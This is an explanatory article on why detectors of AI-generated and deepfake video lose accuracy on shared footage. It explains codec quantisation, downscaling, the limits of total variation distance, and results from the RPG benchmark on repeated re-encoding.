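# Why synthetic media detectors fail on grainy, compressed and re-encoded footage

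## How detectors work and what a video goes through before it is checked

A synthetic media detector is software that scores how likely it is that AI generated or altered a video, image or sound recording. Newsrooms, fact-checkers, platforms and investigators use detectors to tell fakes from camera footage. Detectors tend to do well on clean files, meaning files fresh from a generator or a good camera, and much worse on the files people share. They rely on traces, which are statistical patterns that a generator, an editing tool or a camera leaves in a file, usually invisible to the eye. By the time anyone checks a clip, phones, messaging apps and platforms have often shrunk and recompressed it several times, and the detector can use only the traces that remain.

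Detection is passive, meaning that a detector needs only the content of the file. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) phrases the question for a detector as "does it look fake?" Provenance data and watermarks are used to establish where the file came from, and a camera, editing program or generator must add them on purpose. Provenance data, as in the C2PA standard, is a record of a file's origin and edits. A watermark, as in Google's SynthID, is an invisible signal in the pixels or sound.

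### Face swaps and wholly generated video

The older branch of detection concerns faces. A face swap replaces one person's face with another's and keeps the pose, lighting and background. Reenactment keeps the person but takes the expressions from a second video, and lip-sync editing changes little more than the mouth, to fit new audio. In all three, most of the frame is still camera footage. The software has to find, crop and align the face, then blend the new version back in. According to Gazis and colleagues, this can leave warped geometry, breaks at the boundary and bad blending. A face-swap detector can therefore concentrate on the face and its edges.

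A generator makes every pixel of a wholly generated video, so the video has no pasted region. It may also have no face, showing only a flooded street or a burning warehouse. For this reason, *MTOR* (2026), which proposes a detector for such video, treats the task as separate from deepfake detection. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) leaves face deepfakes out of its benchmark.

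The division isn't exact, because AI can also change part of a real video without swapping a face. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,000 videos, includes real scenes with new lighting, real footage in which a generator has replaced the whole person, and real clips that a generator has extended. Some detectors aim to cover the full range. For example, *CMTA* (2026) describes UNITE, which covers face manipulation, background edits and fully generated video.

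### The four families of detectors

Liu and colleagues sort detectors by the evidence they use, from pixel statistics to the meaning of the scene.

Some detectors look for frequency and forensic traces in the pixels. A picture is a sum of patterns, some of which vary slowly across the frame (a clear sky) and some quickly (hair, gravel, sensor noise), and the quick ones are called high frequencies. Many generators compose a reduced version of the picture and then enlarge it, which is called up-sampling. Diffusion models, now the usual kind, produce the picture by gradually removing noise. Both operations leave slight regularities in the fine detail. FreqNet works on the high frequencies directly. WaveRep's developers altered particular bands of detail in its training data to steer it towards the middle and high frequencies. FIRE, like the earlier image detector DIRE that *RobustSora* (2025)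 summarises, relies on reconstruction error. It has a diffusion model rebuild the picture and measures the difference, because such a model should be able to rebuild a generated picture more closely than a photograph. Cameras also leave low-level traces, including each sensor's faint, fixed noise pattern. VideoFACT combines forensic traces with the context of the scene to locate altered parts of a frame.

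Foundation-feature detectors use a large image model trained for another purpose, usually CLIP. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to turn any picture into a list of numbers, called features, that summarizes its content and appearance. The detector's developers leave CLIP unchanged, or nearly so, and train a small classifier to sort these lists into real and fake. UFD, RINE and GenD all work this way. Features from such a broad model might also help detect fakes from generators absent from the classifier's training data. These detectors do not analyze motion. *Rethinking the Readout* (2026) explains that they score a video's frames individually and combine the scores.

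Spatio-temporal detectors measure how a clip changes from frame to frame. D3, for example, takes some feature $x$ of each frame. The change in $x$ from one frame to the next is a kind of speed, and the change in that change, $x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}$, is a kind of acceleration. The acceleration is 0 for the values 10, 12, 14 and −2 for 10, 13, 14. D3 computes statistics of this acceleration over the clip. Measurements in *MTOR* give the idea some support. In GenVideo, a large collection of real and generated clips, generated video persisted more from frame to frame and varied less than real video. STALL estimates how probable each frame and each transition would be in real footage, and SPLIT measures incoherence between small patches of the picture. D3, STALL and SPLIT need no training on fakes, whereas AIGVDet, another spatio-temporal detector, learns its motion patterns from examples.

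Other detectors are built on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Most of these detectors judge what the scene shows, such as a hand that gains a finger or a sign whose letters change as the camera moves. *Artifact-Bench* (2026) sorts these visible faults into 30 types, which cover the structure of objects, continuity over time and whether the scene makes sense. A single fault can belong to several types. *Verus-Insight* (2026) describes a system that plans what to inspect in the particular clip, verifies the evidence for each suspicion, and then combines the findings into a verdict. Skyra-RL and Ivy-xDetector likewise explain their verdicts in words. MM-Det also contains a VLM, but uses it only to extract features and leaves the decision to an ordinary classifier.

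### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Whatever evidence a detector uses, it outputs a score, and a higher score means the clip is more likely fake. This holds even for detectors that answer in words. Liu and colleagues take the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "fake" and "real" and score the clip by log *p*(fake) − log *p*(real). The detector calls a clip fake if its score is above a threshold. Suppose a detector scores ten clips, five fake and five real, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented).

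| Clip | Truth | Score | Verdict at threshold 0.50 | Verdict at threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fake | 0.95 | fake | fake |
| B | fake | 0.80 | fake | fake |
| C | real | 0.70 | fake (wrong) | real |
| D | fake | 0.60 | fake | real (wrong) |
| E | fake | 0.40 | real (wrong) | real (wrong) |
| F | real | 0.35 | real | real |
| G | real | 0.20 | real | real |
| H | fake | 0.15 | real (wrong) | real (wrong) |
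| I | real | 0.10 | real | real |
| J | real | 0.05 | real | real |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of fakes that the detector correctly labels fake. At a threshold of 0.50 it catches A, B and D, so the TPR is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real clips that it wrongly labels fake. At the same threshold it mislabels only C, so the FPR is 1 out of 5, or 20%. If the threshold is raised to 0.75, the same detector no longer flags C and the FPR falls to zero, but it also misses D and the TPR drops to 40%.

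AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores above a randomly chosen real clip. Five fakes and five real clips make 25 pairs. Fakes A and B each outscore all five real clips, D and E each outscore four, and H outscores two. That puts 20 of the 25 pairs in the right order, for an AUC of 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUC well below 0.5 means the detector ranks real clips as more suspicious than fakes.

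"TPR at 1% FPR" again uses a threshold, set so that only 1% of real clips are flagged, and measures the share of fakes that score above it. With five real clips, 1% allows no false alarms, so the threshold must be at or above C's 0.70, and the detector catches A and B, or 40% of the fakes. (A serious measurement needs at least hundreds of real clips.) This number can differ sharply from AUC. If C had scored 0.97 instead of 0.70, AUC would have fallen only from 0.80 to 0.72, but TPR at 1% FPR would have fallen to zero, because no fake would have scored higher than C. Liu and colleagues report it because every false accusation against a real video harms people. They avoid plain accuracy, which would be misleading because about 70% of the clips in their benchmark are fake, and a program that always answered "fake" would be right about 70% of the time.

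### From the source to the person who checks

A digital video is a sequence of still pictures called frames. *Vronicle* (2021) puts the size of one raw 720p frame (1280 × 720 pixels) at about 2.8 MB, so one second of video at 30 frames per second would take about 84 MB. A codec is a method for compressing video and unpacking it again. With H.264, one of the most widely used codecs, a typical file can be over a hundred times smaller than the raw video. *Identification of Social-Media Platform of Videos through the Use of Shared Features* (2021) describes how the encoder stores some frames whole, much as a JPEG stores a photograph, and the others as predictions based on neighbouring frames. The encoder also permanently removes fine detail by rounding, which is called quantisation. The compressed video is then stored in a container, such as an MP4 file, along with metadata that includes the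 information a player needs for decoding and often the date, time and place of recording.

Suppose a passer-by films a warehouse fire on an iPhone, at 1080p and 60 frames per second. Even the original file may differ from what reached the sensor. For photographs, at least, the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* points out that iPhone features such as Smart HDR and Night mode use AI to improve the picture at the moment of capture. The phone encodes the video in HEVC, the successor to H.264, or in H.264 itself if the owner has chosen the "Most Compatible" setting.

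If a generator had made the fire video, the starting file could look much the same from the outside. Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* describes 8-second clips with sound at 720p, 1080p or 4K, and its sample code saves them as MP4 files. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announces Seedance 2.5, a model that makes 30 seconds of video and sound in one pass. People who make fakes also tend to re-encode them at the end, and Gazis and colleagues list this as an ordinary stage of production, along with colour matching and noise reduction. A fake may therefore show signs of compression before anyone has shared it.

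The passer-by sends the clip to a friend. Over AirDrop, Messages or email, the phone may convert it to H.264 if the friend's device can't handle HEVC. Messaging apps usually cut the resolution too. When WhatsApp introduced an HD option, 9to5Mac reported that the standard setting sent video at 480p and the HD setting at 720p. Discord compresses uploads to 480p by default, and its other settings run from 360p to 1080p. If the passer-by used WhatsApp's standard setting, the friend now has a 480p H.264 file with about a fifth of the original pixels.

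The friend posts it publicly, and the platform re-encodes the video, which means it decompresses the file and compresses it again. Platforms do this to nearly every upload. Facebook (2021) described making quick H.264 versions at 360p, 480p, 720p and 1080p, then versions in more efficient codecs for the videos it expected people to watch most. In Streaming Media's *How Meta Deploys AV1 on Facebook From Reels to Stories to Messenger*, a manager at Meta, Facebook's parent company, explains that a video with few viewers gets only the basic encoding, although AV1, a newer codec, accounts for 70% of the video Facebook delivers. Meta processes over a billion video uploads a day, and the versions of one upload can differ in codec, resolution, frame rate and quality. The viewer's app switches between them as the connection changes, so two people who save the same post may well end up with different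 files.

For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues examined real uploads to six services and made a compression profile for each. The resolutions and frame rates below are upper limits. CRF, the constant rate factor, is the quality setting of common H.264 and HEVC encoders. A higher number means stronger compression, though the two codecs' scales are not exactly equivalent.

| Service | Codec | Resolution | Frames per second | CRF |
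|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | HEVC | 720p | 30 | 10 |
| TikTok | HEVC | 1080p | 60 | 20 |
| WhatsApp | H.264 | 720p | 60 | 24 |
| RedNote | H.264 | 720p | 30 | 22 |
| WeChat | H.264 | 720p | 30 | 22 |
| X | H.264 | 720p | 30 | 23 |

If the friend posts the video of the fire on X, it drops from 60 frames per second to 30. A stranger then downloads it and uploads it to TikTok, which allows 1080p at 60 frames per second. The new file is in HEVC, like the iPhone original, but the missing pixels and frames don't come back. The clip now has a repost chain, a series of re-encodings on different services, and nothing obvious in the file shows how long the chain is.

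Metadata rarely survives this processing intact. *Forensic Analysis of Video Files Using Metadata* (2021) found that TikTok and Weibo alter it enough to defeat forensic methods that depend on it. According to *Efficient video integrity analysis through container characterization* (2021), files from Avidemux and ExifTool had identical container structures after YouTube processed them. In a test set, however, a file's format can reveal whether a clip is fake. If all the real clips used one codec and all the fakes another, a detector could score well by learning the codec. Ma and colleagues therefore convert every clip to H.264, and Liu and colleagues strip the metadata from theirs.

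The fact-checker who looks into the fire usually has only the last file in the chain, or perhaps somebody's screen recording of it. The detector can then lose more detail, because many detectors shrink or crop each frame to a fixed size before scoring it. One of the VLM-based detectors that Liu and colleagues tested takes in video at its native resolution and full length to keep the high-frequency detail that resizing would remove.

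## How compression and downscaling remove the traces

Up-sampling and denoising leave fine, faint patterns, and video encoders save much of their space by discarding that kind of detail. This is much of the reason detectors do worse on footage that has been shared.

### Where generator traces come from

The early studies concerned GANs (generative adversarial networks), the leading image generators before diffusion models. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, examined StyleGAN, which turned 100 numbers into a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels through a series of up-sampling layers. Each layer fills in the missing pixels by copying or blending their neighbours. It follows the same rule everywhere, so it leaves a pattern that repeats at fixed intervals. In the average spectrum of 10,000 generated images, Frank and colleagues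 found a grid of peaks that photographs lacked. When they trained StyleGAN with three different up-sampling methods, the grid was fainter for methods that blended more neighbouring pixels, which is good evidence that up-sampling causes it. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, also attributed GANs' failure to reproduce the spectra of natural images to up-sampling.

The traces a generator leaves depend on the design of its up-sampling layers. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) reports that up-sampling by copying or averaging biases a generator towards too little fine detail, while layers that insert zeros or rearrange values tend to add checkerboard patterns, though up-sampling alone can't explain every discrepancy. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) traces the high-frequency errors to the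 last up-sampling layer, because the earlier layers produce images too small to contain the highest frequencies of the final one. Changing that layer removed most of the discrepancy. A new generator with a different design may therefore lack these traces. According to *S^2F-Net* (2026), newer generators already have smoother spectra, which weakens detectors built around fixed GAN patterns.

Many diffusion models denoise in a compressed space, then use a decoder to produce the pixels. The decoder is one half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied inpainting, in which a model replaces one part of a photograph but passes the whole photograph through the autoencoder. Inpainting also shifts the spectrum of the background outside the replaced part.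 Compressing and rebuilding the photograph with the autoencoder alone reproduced 97.3% of that shift, and the denoiser added only 1.6%. However, the denoiser doesn't have to create new content in the background, so these figures may understate its share in a wholly generated picture.

Nebioglu and colleagues also explain why the decoder loses fine noise. They treat a photograph as a scene plus random sensor noise. The autoencoder has little room to store the noise, so the rebuilt picture with the smallest expected squared error is an average over all the values the noise could have taken. The noise cancels out in this average, which leaves the rebuilt picture with less power at high frequencies.

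Some decoder traces differ even between versions of the same autoencoder. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes a generated image that barely changed when passed through the autoencoder of its own generator, SDXL 1.0. Version 0.9 of that autoencoder changed it three times as much. Video decoders also leave a trace over time. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VAE Rhythm* that most of them decode frames in groups, usually of four, and that a frame's fidelity depends on its position in the group. The resulting rhythm was significantly stronger than in real clips for 30 of the 36 generator variants they compared, including Sora, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0.

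These traces are small, and many lie at high frequencies because natural pictures have little energy there. The power in a photograph falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so each doubling of the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. A weak regularity would be lost among the large, slow variations of a sky or a wall, but it stands out at high frequencies. People don't see it there, and Sun and colleagues argue that developers therefore have no reason to remove it.

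### What a video encoder discards

JPEG is the simplest place to start, because a video encoder treats its whole frames in a similar way. JPEG cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It rewrites the 64 brightness values $f(x,y)$ of a block as 64 coefficients, using the discrete cosine transform:

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

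Here $C(0)=1/\sqrt2$, and $C$ is 1 otherwise. $F(0,0)$ gives the average brightness of the block, and $F(7,7)$ gives the strength of its finest pattern, which resembles a checkerboard. The transform itself loses almost no information, since the inverse formula recovers the pixels.

The loss comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step $q$, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. The decoder multiplies it by $q$ again. In the standard JPEG table for brightness, the step is 16 for $F(0,0)$ and 99 for $F(7,7)$. Common JPEG software scales the table according to the quality setting $Q$. For settings of 50 and above, it multiplies every step by $(200-2Q)/100$, which is 0.1 at quality 95 and 0.5 at quality 75. If $F(7,7)$ is 12, the decoder restores it as 10 at quality 95, where the step rounds to 10, but as 0 at quality 75, where the step rounds to 50.

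| | Quality 95 | Quality 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Step for *F*(7,7) | 10 | 50 |
| 12 divided by the step | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Number stored | 1 | 0 |
| Coefficient after decoding | 10 | 0 |

A coefficient of 12 changes each pixel by at most about 3 brightness levels out of 255. Quality 75, an ordinary setting, erases this pattern even at twice the strength.

H.264 also uses a block transform, on blocks of 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 pixels, and sets its quantisation step with a quantisation parameter (QP) from 0 to 51. The step is approximately $2^{(QP-4)/6}$, so it doubles every 6 QP. It is 8 at QP 22, 16 at QP 28 and 32 at QP 34. A coefficient of 10 becomes 8 at QP 22 and 0 at QP 34. At a given CRF, the encoder still varies QP from frame to frame and often from block to block. By default, H.264 applies the same step to high and low frequencies, and the high ones are rounded to zero more often because they are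 smaller to begin with.

For most frames, the encoder searches nearby frames for a patch that resembles the current block, records how far the patch has moved, and subtracts it from the block. It then transforms and rounds only the remaining difference, called the residual. If the whole residual rounds to zero, the player copies the matching patch unchanged. Suppose the grain in a generated sky varies by about one brightness level over each group of four frames. That variation produces residual coefficients of roughly 1, which a rounding step of 8 turns into zeros, so the sky stops varying. Sensor noise in camera footage, which changes at random from frame to frame, disappears in the same way, so real video also loses one of its identifying traces.

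H.264 then normally applies a deblocking filter to hide the seams between blocks. The filter can change up to three pixels on each side of a seam. It leaves large differences across the seam alone, since they are probably edges in the scene, and smooths small ones, including any faint trace that crosses the seam. The encoder predicts later frames from the smoothed frame, so the loss carries into them.

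In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) used a denoiser to subtract the visible content from 150 videos per generator, then averaged the spectra of what was left. The spectra of the uncompressed generated videos had sharp spatial and temporal peaks that those of real videos lacked. H.264 compression removed most of the spatial peaks and all of the temporal peaks for the generator OpenSora-Plan.

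### What downscaling discards

By the sampling theorem, a pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, one light and one dark, so a row of 1280 pixels can hold up to 640 cycles and a row of 640 pixels only 320. Halving the width and height of a video therefore removes the upper half of the frequencies in each direction. When WhatsApp cuts the passer-by's 1080p video of the warehouse fire to 480p, the copy keeps at most the lowest 44% of the frequencies in each direction. Even a strong trace above that limit is lost, though it might have survived quantisation. Most shared video stores colour at half the width and height, so the colour loses its upper half of frequencies even if the video is never resized.

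When software halves a row of pixels by averaging neighbours, the values 103, 97, 103, 97 become 100, 100, and the pattern is lost. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels survives, slightly weaker, but now repeats every 4, so a detector trained at the original size may miss it. If the software instead drops every second pixel without averaging, patterns too fine for the new grid turn into false coarser ones. The same effect produces moiré when a camera films a screen.

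Downscaling weakens the decoder rhythm that Sun and colleagues found. They passed real clips through a video autoencoder to imprint the rhythm, then looked for it at about half the resolution. Its median strength fell from 0.64 to 0.33, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation follows the four-frame cycle. A detector that shrinks its input weakens the rhythm in the same way. When Sun and colleagues scanned Sora clips at native resolution instead of 256 pixels, their AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.90. Frame-rate conversion can also change a trace's timing. A four-frame rhythm at 24 frames per second repeats about every five frames once a service converts the clip to 30.

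Enlarging a downscaled video restores its size but none of the lost frequencies. Enlarging is also a form of up-sampling, so it can leave real footage with the kind of regular patterns that detectors look for in fakes.

Resizing may sometimes matter more than compression. *Frequency-Aware Robustness Analysis of Deepfake Detection Models* (Xu, 2026) tested three detectors on still images and found that blur shifted their scores about 30 times as much as JPEG compression and twice as much as resizing. I would not give this ranking much weight.

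 The average shifts were all tiny, and some of the paper's figures conflict with one another.

### What the codec adds, and why the damage levels off

Compression also adds patterns. The encoder rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks no longer match exactly where they meet, and faint seams appear at regular intervals across the frame. Ripples, known as ringing, appear beside sharp edges. An edge is a sum of many waves that cancel out on either side of it, and when quantisation deletes the finest waves, the rest no longer cancel. The codec creates both patterns, so they appear in real and fake files alike. Corvi and colleagues found that compression added strong peaks along the horizontal and vertical directions in the spectra of both real and generated video. Generators also leave peaks in these directions, so a detector that relies on such peaks can easily misclassify a video.

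Liu and colleagues compared noise maps of a real frame and a generated version of it. Before re-encoding, the generated frame's map showed scattered edges over smooth areas such as sky and smoke. After 20 simulated re-encodings, these edges were gone and the two maps were nearly indistinguishable, both showing mainly the outline of the central object and the codec's blocks. However, compression does not reproduce every trace of generation in real footage. When Sun and colleagues re-encoded real clips with x264, a common H.264 encoder, the clips did not acquire the four-frame rhythm.

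Most of the damage comes early in a repost chain. Liu and colleagues found that detectors' AUC changed little between 5 and 30 re-encodings. They don't explain the plateau, but rounding may. A coefficient of 12 rounds to 10 at a step of 10, and a second pass with the same step and block grid leaves it at 10. If the next service uses a step of 50, the coefficient rounds to 0, and later rounding can't restore it. In real chains, resizing also shifts the blocks and each encoder makes new predictions, so new fine detail can appear, but it comes from the codec and carries no information about the generator. AUC also can't register further damage once a detector is guessing, because it stays near 0.5 however much worse the video gets.

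### How WaveRep uses the diagonal frequencies

Corvi and colleagues noticed that some generator peaks survived compression along the diagonals of the spectrum, away from the codec's own horizontal and vertical peaks. They cite *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) for earlier findings that diffusion images differ from photographs at medium as well as high frequencies, and that generators reproduce diagonal frequencies less well than horizontal and vertical ones. To check this on video, they passed 100 real videos through the autoencoder of the generator Pyramid Flow and compared each spectrum with the original. The differences were largest at the middle and high diagonal frequencies, and compression reduced but did not remove them.

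WaveRep is a way of training a detector to use those frequencies. The training set has 1,700 clips of each of three kinds: real videos, videos that Pyramid Flow generated from the same captions, and copies of the real videos rebuilt by Pyramid Flow's autoencoder. A rebuilt copy shows the same scene as its original, so the detector can't tell the two apart by subject. Corvi and colleagues compressed the fakes with H.264, like the real clips, at CRF values between 16 and 30.

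Corvi and colleagues then split each frame into frequency bands with a Haar wavelet transform. For two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$, the transform computes $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, which holds the coarse content, and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$, which holds the detail. Pixels of 103 and 97 give about 141.4 and −4.2. The transform repeats the split on the coarse part, for three splits in all, which yields four bands along the rows and four along the columns, or 16 combinations. In some of the training fakes, they replaced low-frequency, horizontal or vertical bands with those of the matching real video, but never the middle and high diagonal bands. These clips are still labelled "fake", so the detector can classify them correctly only by using the bands that remain fake.

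On four recent generators, after one pass of compression, ordinary training gave an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on real clips and on fakes) of 71.0%. The rebuilt copies raised it to 88.2%, and band replacement raised it to 91.8%. WaveRep's advantage over rival methods depends partly on the decision threshold. Retrained on Pyramid Flow and tested on 15 generators, an older image detector called DMID ranked clips almost as well as WaveRep, with an AUC of 0.983 against 0.985. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, DMID's balanced accuracy was 83.8% and WaveRep's was 94.3%. The diagonal frequencies survive one compression pass better than the others, but they also fade with repeated compression, and Liu and colleagues found that WaveRep's performance fell almost to chance within five re-encodings.

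### The limit for any detector

No detector, however good, can use a difference that is no longer in the file. The usual measure of the difference that remains is the total variation distance, or TV. Let $P$ be the distribution of real files and $Q$ that of fakes. TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_E |P(E)-Q(E)|$$

An event here is any property a file can have. If 30% of fakes and 10% of real clips have a particular spectral peak, and no other property separates them better, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2.

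Re-encoding real and fake files in the same way can't raise TV. Any test that separates the re-encoded copies can separate the originals equally well, because the originals can be re-encoded before the test is applied. This is a form of the data-processing inequality. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that an ideal classifier makes at least as many errors on processed data as on the original data. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, describe noisy channels that bring any two distributions strictly closer together. An encoder with fixed settings adds no random noise, so the theory guarantees only that TV doesn't grow.

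TV in turn limits AUC. "The score is above the threshold" is itself an event, so at every threshold the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most TV. The best possible curve of TPR against FPR is then $\min(\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{TV},\,1)$, and the area under it gives

$$\mathrm{AUC}\le \tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves this bound in a study of text, but the proof holds for any two distributions. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) restates the bound for images. By the same reasoning, a detector's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate can be at most the total variation distance plus one percentage point.

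| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is more worrying for a newsroom. At a TV of 0.5, the best possible AUC still looks respectable, but even an ideal detector that flags 1% of real clips misses about half the fakes.

Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated video, before or after sharing, so the bound doesn't give a figure for how well detectors could do today. It also applies to only one file at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, show that TV rises toward 1 as the number of independent samples from the same source grows. A detector could therefore succeed with twenty separate clips from one account where it would fail with a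 single clip. The frames of one clip help less, because they are far from independent.

Real detectors are not ideal, and re-encoding can sometimes improve their accuracy. If a detector was trained only on compressed clips, a pristine file may differ from its training data, and compressing the file can reduce that difference. Turgeman and Tirer consider this case obvious and prove that processing can also help when the training and test data match. Their classifier learns the average of each class from a limited number of examples and assigns a new sample to the nearer average. Irrelevant variation makes the learned averages less accurate, so removing it can help. Suppose each sample consists of 1,000 numbers, there are 100 training examples per class, and the true averages are two standard deviations apart. Their formula then gives an error rate of about 34%. Reducing each sample to 100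 numbers while keeping the full distance between the averages lowers the error rate to about 21%, compared with 16% for an ideal classifier. Compression also discards variation, but it isn't designed to preserve the difference between real and fake. A detector that relies on low-level traces is therefore less likely to benefit than one that relies on the content of the scene.

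## Measured accuracy after repeated re-encoding

The best-known early figures come from FaceForensics++, a dataset that Andreas Rössler and colleagues published in 2019. It contains videos of real faces and copies altered with DeepFakes, Face2Face, FaceSwap or NeuralTextures (Cheng, Gui and Wang, 2026, *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification*). Every video comes in three versions: raw, lightly compressed with H.264 at a setting of 23, and heavily compressed at 40. XceptionNet, the best detector in the 2019 study, was about 99% accurate on the raw videos, 96% on the lightly compressed ones and 81% on the heavily compressed ones. These figures cover old face manipulations and a single round of compression, so they are a poor guide to wholly generated video that has passed through several platforms.

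### How the RPG benchmark imitates sharing

The Reality Perception Gap (RPG) benchmark, published by Liu and colleagues in November 2026, directly tests repeated re-encoding. Detectors trained on older benchmarks score above 97% on them, partly because the real and fake clips differ in accidental ways, such as codec or frame rate. RPG removes many of these differences and then re-encodes every clip at least once.

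The source footage is all real. Liu and colleagues collected 53% of it from YouTube, choosing footage of crime, disasters, surveillance and war because fakes of such events can do serious harm (and VLM-based detectors miss more of them). The rest comes from two public collections of mostly everyday and instructional video. About 3,000 of the 10,000 clips in the benchmark are real, and some of these have camera faults that cause certain detectors to flag them as fake.

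The other 7,000 or so are fakes made from the same footage. To make some of them, a captioning model described a real video, and one of three generators (Wan-2.2, Hunyuan-1.5 or LTX-2) made a new video from the caption and the first frame. These fakes begin with nearly the same picture as their sources, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the subject. The remaining fakes are partial edits. Wan2.2-Animate replaced the person in 150 videos, Hi-Light changed the lighting in 200, and SkyReels-V3 extended real clips.

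Liu and colleagues then put every clip, real or fake, through a chain of simulated uploads that mixed the six platform profiles they had measured. They re-encoded 40% of the clips once, 30% five times, 20% ten times and 10% twenty times, for an average of about six. They also cut each real clip to the length of a fake from the same source, set every clip to 24 frames per second, changed the playback speed of 40% and cropped the borders of 30%. The correct labels stay on a server that returns only overall scores, so developers can't tune a detector to individual clips.

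The simulation leaves out some of the damage that real sharing does. The three generators produced video at 480p or 720p, and every service in the profiles accepts at least 720p and 30 frames per second, so the chains test compression much more than downscaling or dropped frames. RPG hardly measures the detail lost when WhatsApp shrinks a clip from 1080p to 480p. Each simulated upload also uses a standard encoder at a fixed quality setting, whereas platforms run their own encoders.

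### What 18 detectors scored

Liu and colleagues ran 18 detectors with their developers' official settings. None caught more than 15% of the fakes at a 1% false-positive rate. The table lists ten of the detectors, ordered by the share of fakes they caught at that rate. The last two columns use each detector's own threshold.

| Detector | Family | AUC | Fakes caught at 1% FPR | Fakes caught, own threshold | Real clips flagged, own threshold |
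|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Pixel traces | 0.638 | 14.1% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Skyra-RL | VLM | 0.600 | 11.4% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| BusterX++ | VLM | 0.510 | 4.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Ivy-xDetector | VLM | 0.649 | 3.0% | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| GenD | Foundation features | 0.570 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| D3 | Spatio-temporal | 0.693 | 1.3% | 73.9% | 43.9% |
| FIRE | Pixel traces | 0.545 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |
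| VideoFACT | Pixel traces | 0.573 | 1.1% | 62.6% | 52.1% |
| MM-Det | VLM | 0.502 | 1.1% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| SPLIT | Spatio-temporal | 0.568 | 0.9% | 80.6% | 68.4% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, eleven of the 18 detectors caught between 0.4% and 1.6% of fakes, where guessing would catch 1%. WaveRep, the best detector, would catch about 990 of the 7,000 fakes (14%) while wrongly flagging 30 of the 3,000 real clips. Its lead over Skyra-RL is uncertain because the margin of error is 1.6 percentage points for WaveRep and 4.2 for Skyra-RL. People who looked at 22 of the clips did little better than chance.

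D3 has the highest AUC, 0.693, but is almost useless at a 1% false-positive rate because some real clips score as high as its highest-scoring fakes. Those real clips lower its AUC only slightly, but they greatly reduce the share of fakes it catches at a strict threshold. WaveRep has a lower AUC because it doesn't separate most fakes from real footage, but it scores a small group of fakes higher than nearly all real clips.

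A good score in a single column can also mislead. FIRE catches every fake at its own threshold because it labels every clip fake. GenD flags only 1% of real clips, but it flags hardly any fakes either. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that users first set such a detector's threshold on separate clips of known origin.

### New generators and re-encoding do separate damage

A detector may score low on RPG because it never worked well, because the generators and scenes are unfamiliar to it, or because re-encoding removed the evidence it relies on. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues took the strongest detector of each family at a 1% false-positive rate and tested it under three conditions. They ran it on AIGVDBench, the earlier benchmark by Ma and colleagues, to check that it works at all. They then ran it on RPG's clips before any simulated upload, and on the same clips after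 5 to 30 re-encodings.

The table gives AUC, which falls between the first and second conditions because of generator shift, the loss of accuracy on output from generators that a detector was not trained on, and possibly because the scenes are new. Only the re-encoding changes between the second and third conditions. The last figures for WaveRep and Skyra-RL are calculated from the losses that Liu and colleagues report.

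| Detector | AIGVDBench | RPG before re-encoding | RPG after five or more re-encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.98 | 0.93 | about 0.52 |
| Skyra-RL | 0.74 | 0.63 | about 0.57 |
| D3 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 |

WaveRep handles new generators well but loses nearly everything to re-encoding. Skyra-RL, which judges what the scene shows, loses more to the new clips (0.11) than to re-encoding (0.06). GenD, the fourth detector in the test, loses 0.08 to re-encoding. This pattern fits the mechanism in the previous section, in which platform encoders remove the fine detail that WaveRep depends on but mostly preserve visible content such as the shape of a hand or the letters on a sign.

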